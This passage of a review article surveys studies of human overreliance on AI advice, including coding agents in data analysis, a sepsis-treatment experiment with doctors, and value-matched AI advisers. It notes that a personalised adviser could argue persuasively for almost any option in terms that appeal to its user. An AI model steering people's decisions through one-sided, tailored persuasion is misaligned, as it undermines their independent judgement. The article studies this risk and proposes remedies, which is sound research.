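Experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the influence, according to 凤凰网, though 50 people are too few to rule out moderate differences. Expertise seems to help more when the agent's work can be wrong, because a careful expert can find the error. In the farming task, neither option contained an error. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) studied 20 professionals who thought aloud while completing a real data-science hiring assessment with the same AI agent.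 Those who delegated more finished more of the assessment but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and finished less as a result.

### Overreliance without wrong advice

The idea of overreliance could be extended to cases where an agent's preference settles a decision that a person, or their employer, meant to settle by human judgement. Under this definition, the same 72 points could be harmless for a choice between two equivalent software packages and serious for a choice about which farms count. The definition also makes overreliance depend on what people want from an expert, which no experiment can establish.

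Working without an agent also has drawbacks. 凤凰网 reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it. The comparison may not be fair, because the coin flips decided how each agent leaned, not who had one, but the difference in flaws is large. An analyst who refused an agent's help to stay independent might well produce a worse report, so it makes sense to treat dependence on an agent's coding separately from dependence on its judgement.

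The analyst's choice among defensible measures may hardly matter for a single cooperative. The harm would come from many analysts using the same model. If one model's preferences settled the analytical choices of ten teams, their matching conclusions are closer to one result than to ten independent ones. The researchers warn of such false consensus, including in research meant to check whether AI systems are safe.

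Human analysts can be biased too. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) draws on a project in which many teams analysed the same data to find out whether immigration reduces support for social policy. A reanalysis by Borjas and Breznau found that the researchers' beliefs about the question were a major source of the differences between teams' results. When two AI coding agents received a prompt giving them an anti-immigration belief, their average estimates did not detectably change. Relying on an agent might therefore remove some personal bias along with the variety. But if everyone's agent makes the same choices, people can no longer check a result by comparing the conclusions of researchers with different beliefs.

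### Doctors who chose a treatment near the advised one

An expert can also use advice without accepting it. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues studied this in 228 critical-care doctors in the United States (*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, 2026). Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat its effects on circulation partly with fluids and with vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The study's six cases were based on real patients, and each had 14 to 16 possible treatments. Each doctor handled four to six cases, one of them without AI.

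These cases fall between having one right answer and having none. Five sepsis experts rated every treatment from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). One to four treatments per case received the top rating, and Sivaraman and colleagues counted those as optimal. Doctors working without AI chose, between them, an average of 7.7 different treatments per case.

The AI system ranked treatments by how often similar patients had died after receiving them. In an earlier test on the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations looked better overall than what the patients' doctors had done, but this advantage disappeared for some kinds of complex case. The experiment used complex cases only, so much of the advice was poor. Each doctor saw advice in one of three formats:

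| Advice | Doctors chose an optimal treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have by always following it. They also did significantly better than doctors who saw options to avoid. They did better than doctors without AI too, but that difference could be due to chance (*p* = .077). The safest conclusion is that poor advice in this format did no measurable harm and may have helped.

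Sivaraman and colleagues placed the treatments on a grid, with fluids on one axis and vasopressors on the other. They called a treatment *adjacent* if it matched the AI's recommendation on one axis and was one step away on the other. If the AI recommends up to a litre of fluid and one vasopressor, a doctor who gives the fluid without a vasopressor has chosen an adjacent treatment. The usual measures would count this as rejecting the advice, even if the doctor would have done something quite different without it.

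When the AI's recommendation was poor, doctors chose adjacent treatments in 38.8% of cases, compared with 25.5% without AI. When it was good, they chose adjacent treatments in 21.3% of cases, compared with 48.7% without AI. The two changes differed significantly, though the rise with poor advice, taken alone, could be due to chance. With poor advice, adjacent treatments were also much more likely to be optimal than treatments further away. Sivaraman and colleagues call this pattern *advice adaptation* and think an unexpected recommendation led doctors to reconsider the case and then move part of the way towards the recommendation.

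The doctors still overrelied on the AI to some extent. They chose exactly the recommended treatment in 26.8% of cases, up from 8.0% without AI, and the increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor. There is also little direct evidence that they reconsidered, since only seven of the 158 doctors who left comments said the AI had made them think harder or reassess the patient. Five of those seven were in the group with a single recommendation. Because there were only six cases, the benefit of adjacent treatments may depend on where the best treatments happened to lie on the grid.

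This finding weakens the view that people use good aids too little, at least when that view is taken as general advice to accept more recommendations. An aid that looked good on its whole record gave poor advice on the cases where doctors most needed help. Always following it would have reduced the share of optimal treatments by about 15 percentage points compared with no AI. The doctors gained most when they treated the recommendation as a starting point. The coding agent's users could have done something similar by reporting results under both measures of productivity.

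### Choosing an adviser by its reasons

When no answer is known to be right, people may judge an adviser partly by whether they share its reasons. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had 121 people fill in a questionnaire about their values and then consider eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. The first recommended the decision that fitted the person's values and justified it with those values. The second recommended the same decision for reasons the person valued less. The third appealed to the person's own values but recommended the opposite decision.

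For example, a person who values family more than achievement might read that they should take a promotion because the extra money would help them care for their children. People chose the adviser that shared only their values most often, in 40% of cases, about 10 points more than the one that shared only their decision and 8 points more than the one that shared both. The preference was modest, since random choice would give each adviser 33%. It also may not show that people wanted to hear disagreement, because the researchers inferred the favoured decision from the questionnaire, and someone who values family may have wanted the promotion all along.

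When participants then considered using the same advisers for new tasks, the preference weakened. Their choices shifted by 12.9 points from the adviser that shared only their reasons towards the one that shared both their reasons and their decision. People refused to use any adviser more often when the task gave it more control, from 12% when they would only consult it to 38% when it would act for them. These were hypothetical choices between advisers, so they don't show whether people would follow the advice.

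The replies in this study also show that a reason matched to a user's values can prove little. The researchers could justify either decision from either value, so a personalised adviser could argue for almost anything in terms that appeal to its user. A one-sided case for a defensible option may contain no mistakes, and a person can check every statement in it without learning why someone else would choose differently. The view that seeing the reasons helps people judge advice relies on mistakes in the reasons to reveal bad advice, so it may not apply here.

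### Showing both sides or asking first

Herdağdelen and colleagues propose that agents give the best argument for each option, or ask for the person's view before offering their own. According to KIberblick, they also suggest making decision points visible during the work and having teams decide in advance which decisions need independent human judgement and set aside time for them. Turner thinks analysts could do part of this now by writing standing instructions for the agent to point out each choice and explain why a competent analyst might disagree.

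The pilot study by Bansal and colleagues gives some support to showing both sides, since overreliance rose less when the display also highlighted words that favoured the opposite answer. But in the sepsis experiment, doctors who saw two or three options did no better than doctors without AI. They often settled on one of the listed treatments, whether or not the list was good, and one complained that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". This suggests that alternatives can add work without improving judgement, though a list of treatments is not the same as a good argument for each. An agent with a strong default preference might also argue more convincingly for the option it favours. Researchers could test for this by using the same coin flip to vary which option the agent favours before it argues for both.

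Asking for the analyst's view first would stop the agent from supplying one before the analyst has thought about the question. The analyst might still give up that view, since participants in the farming task who had already taken a side gave it up 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. But the view would be on record, so a reviewer could see which decisions changed after the agent gave its argument.
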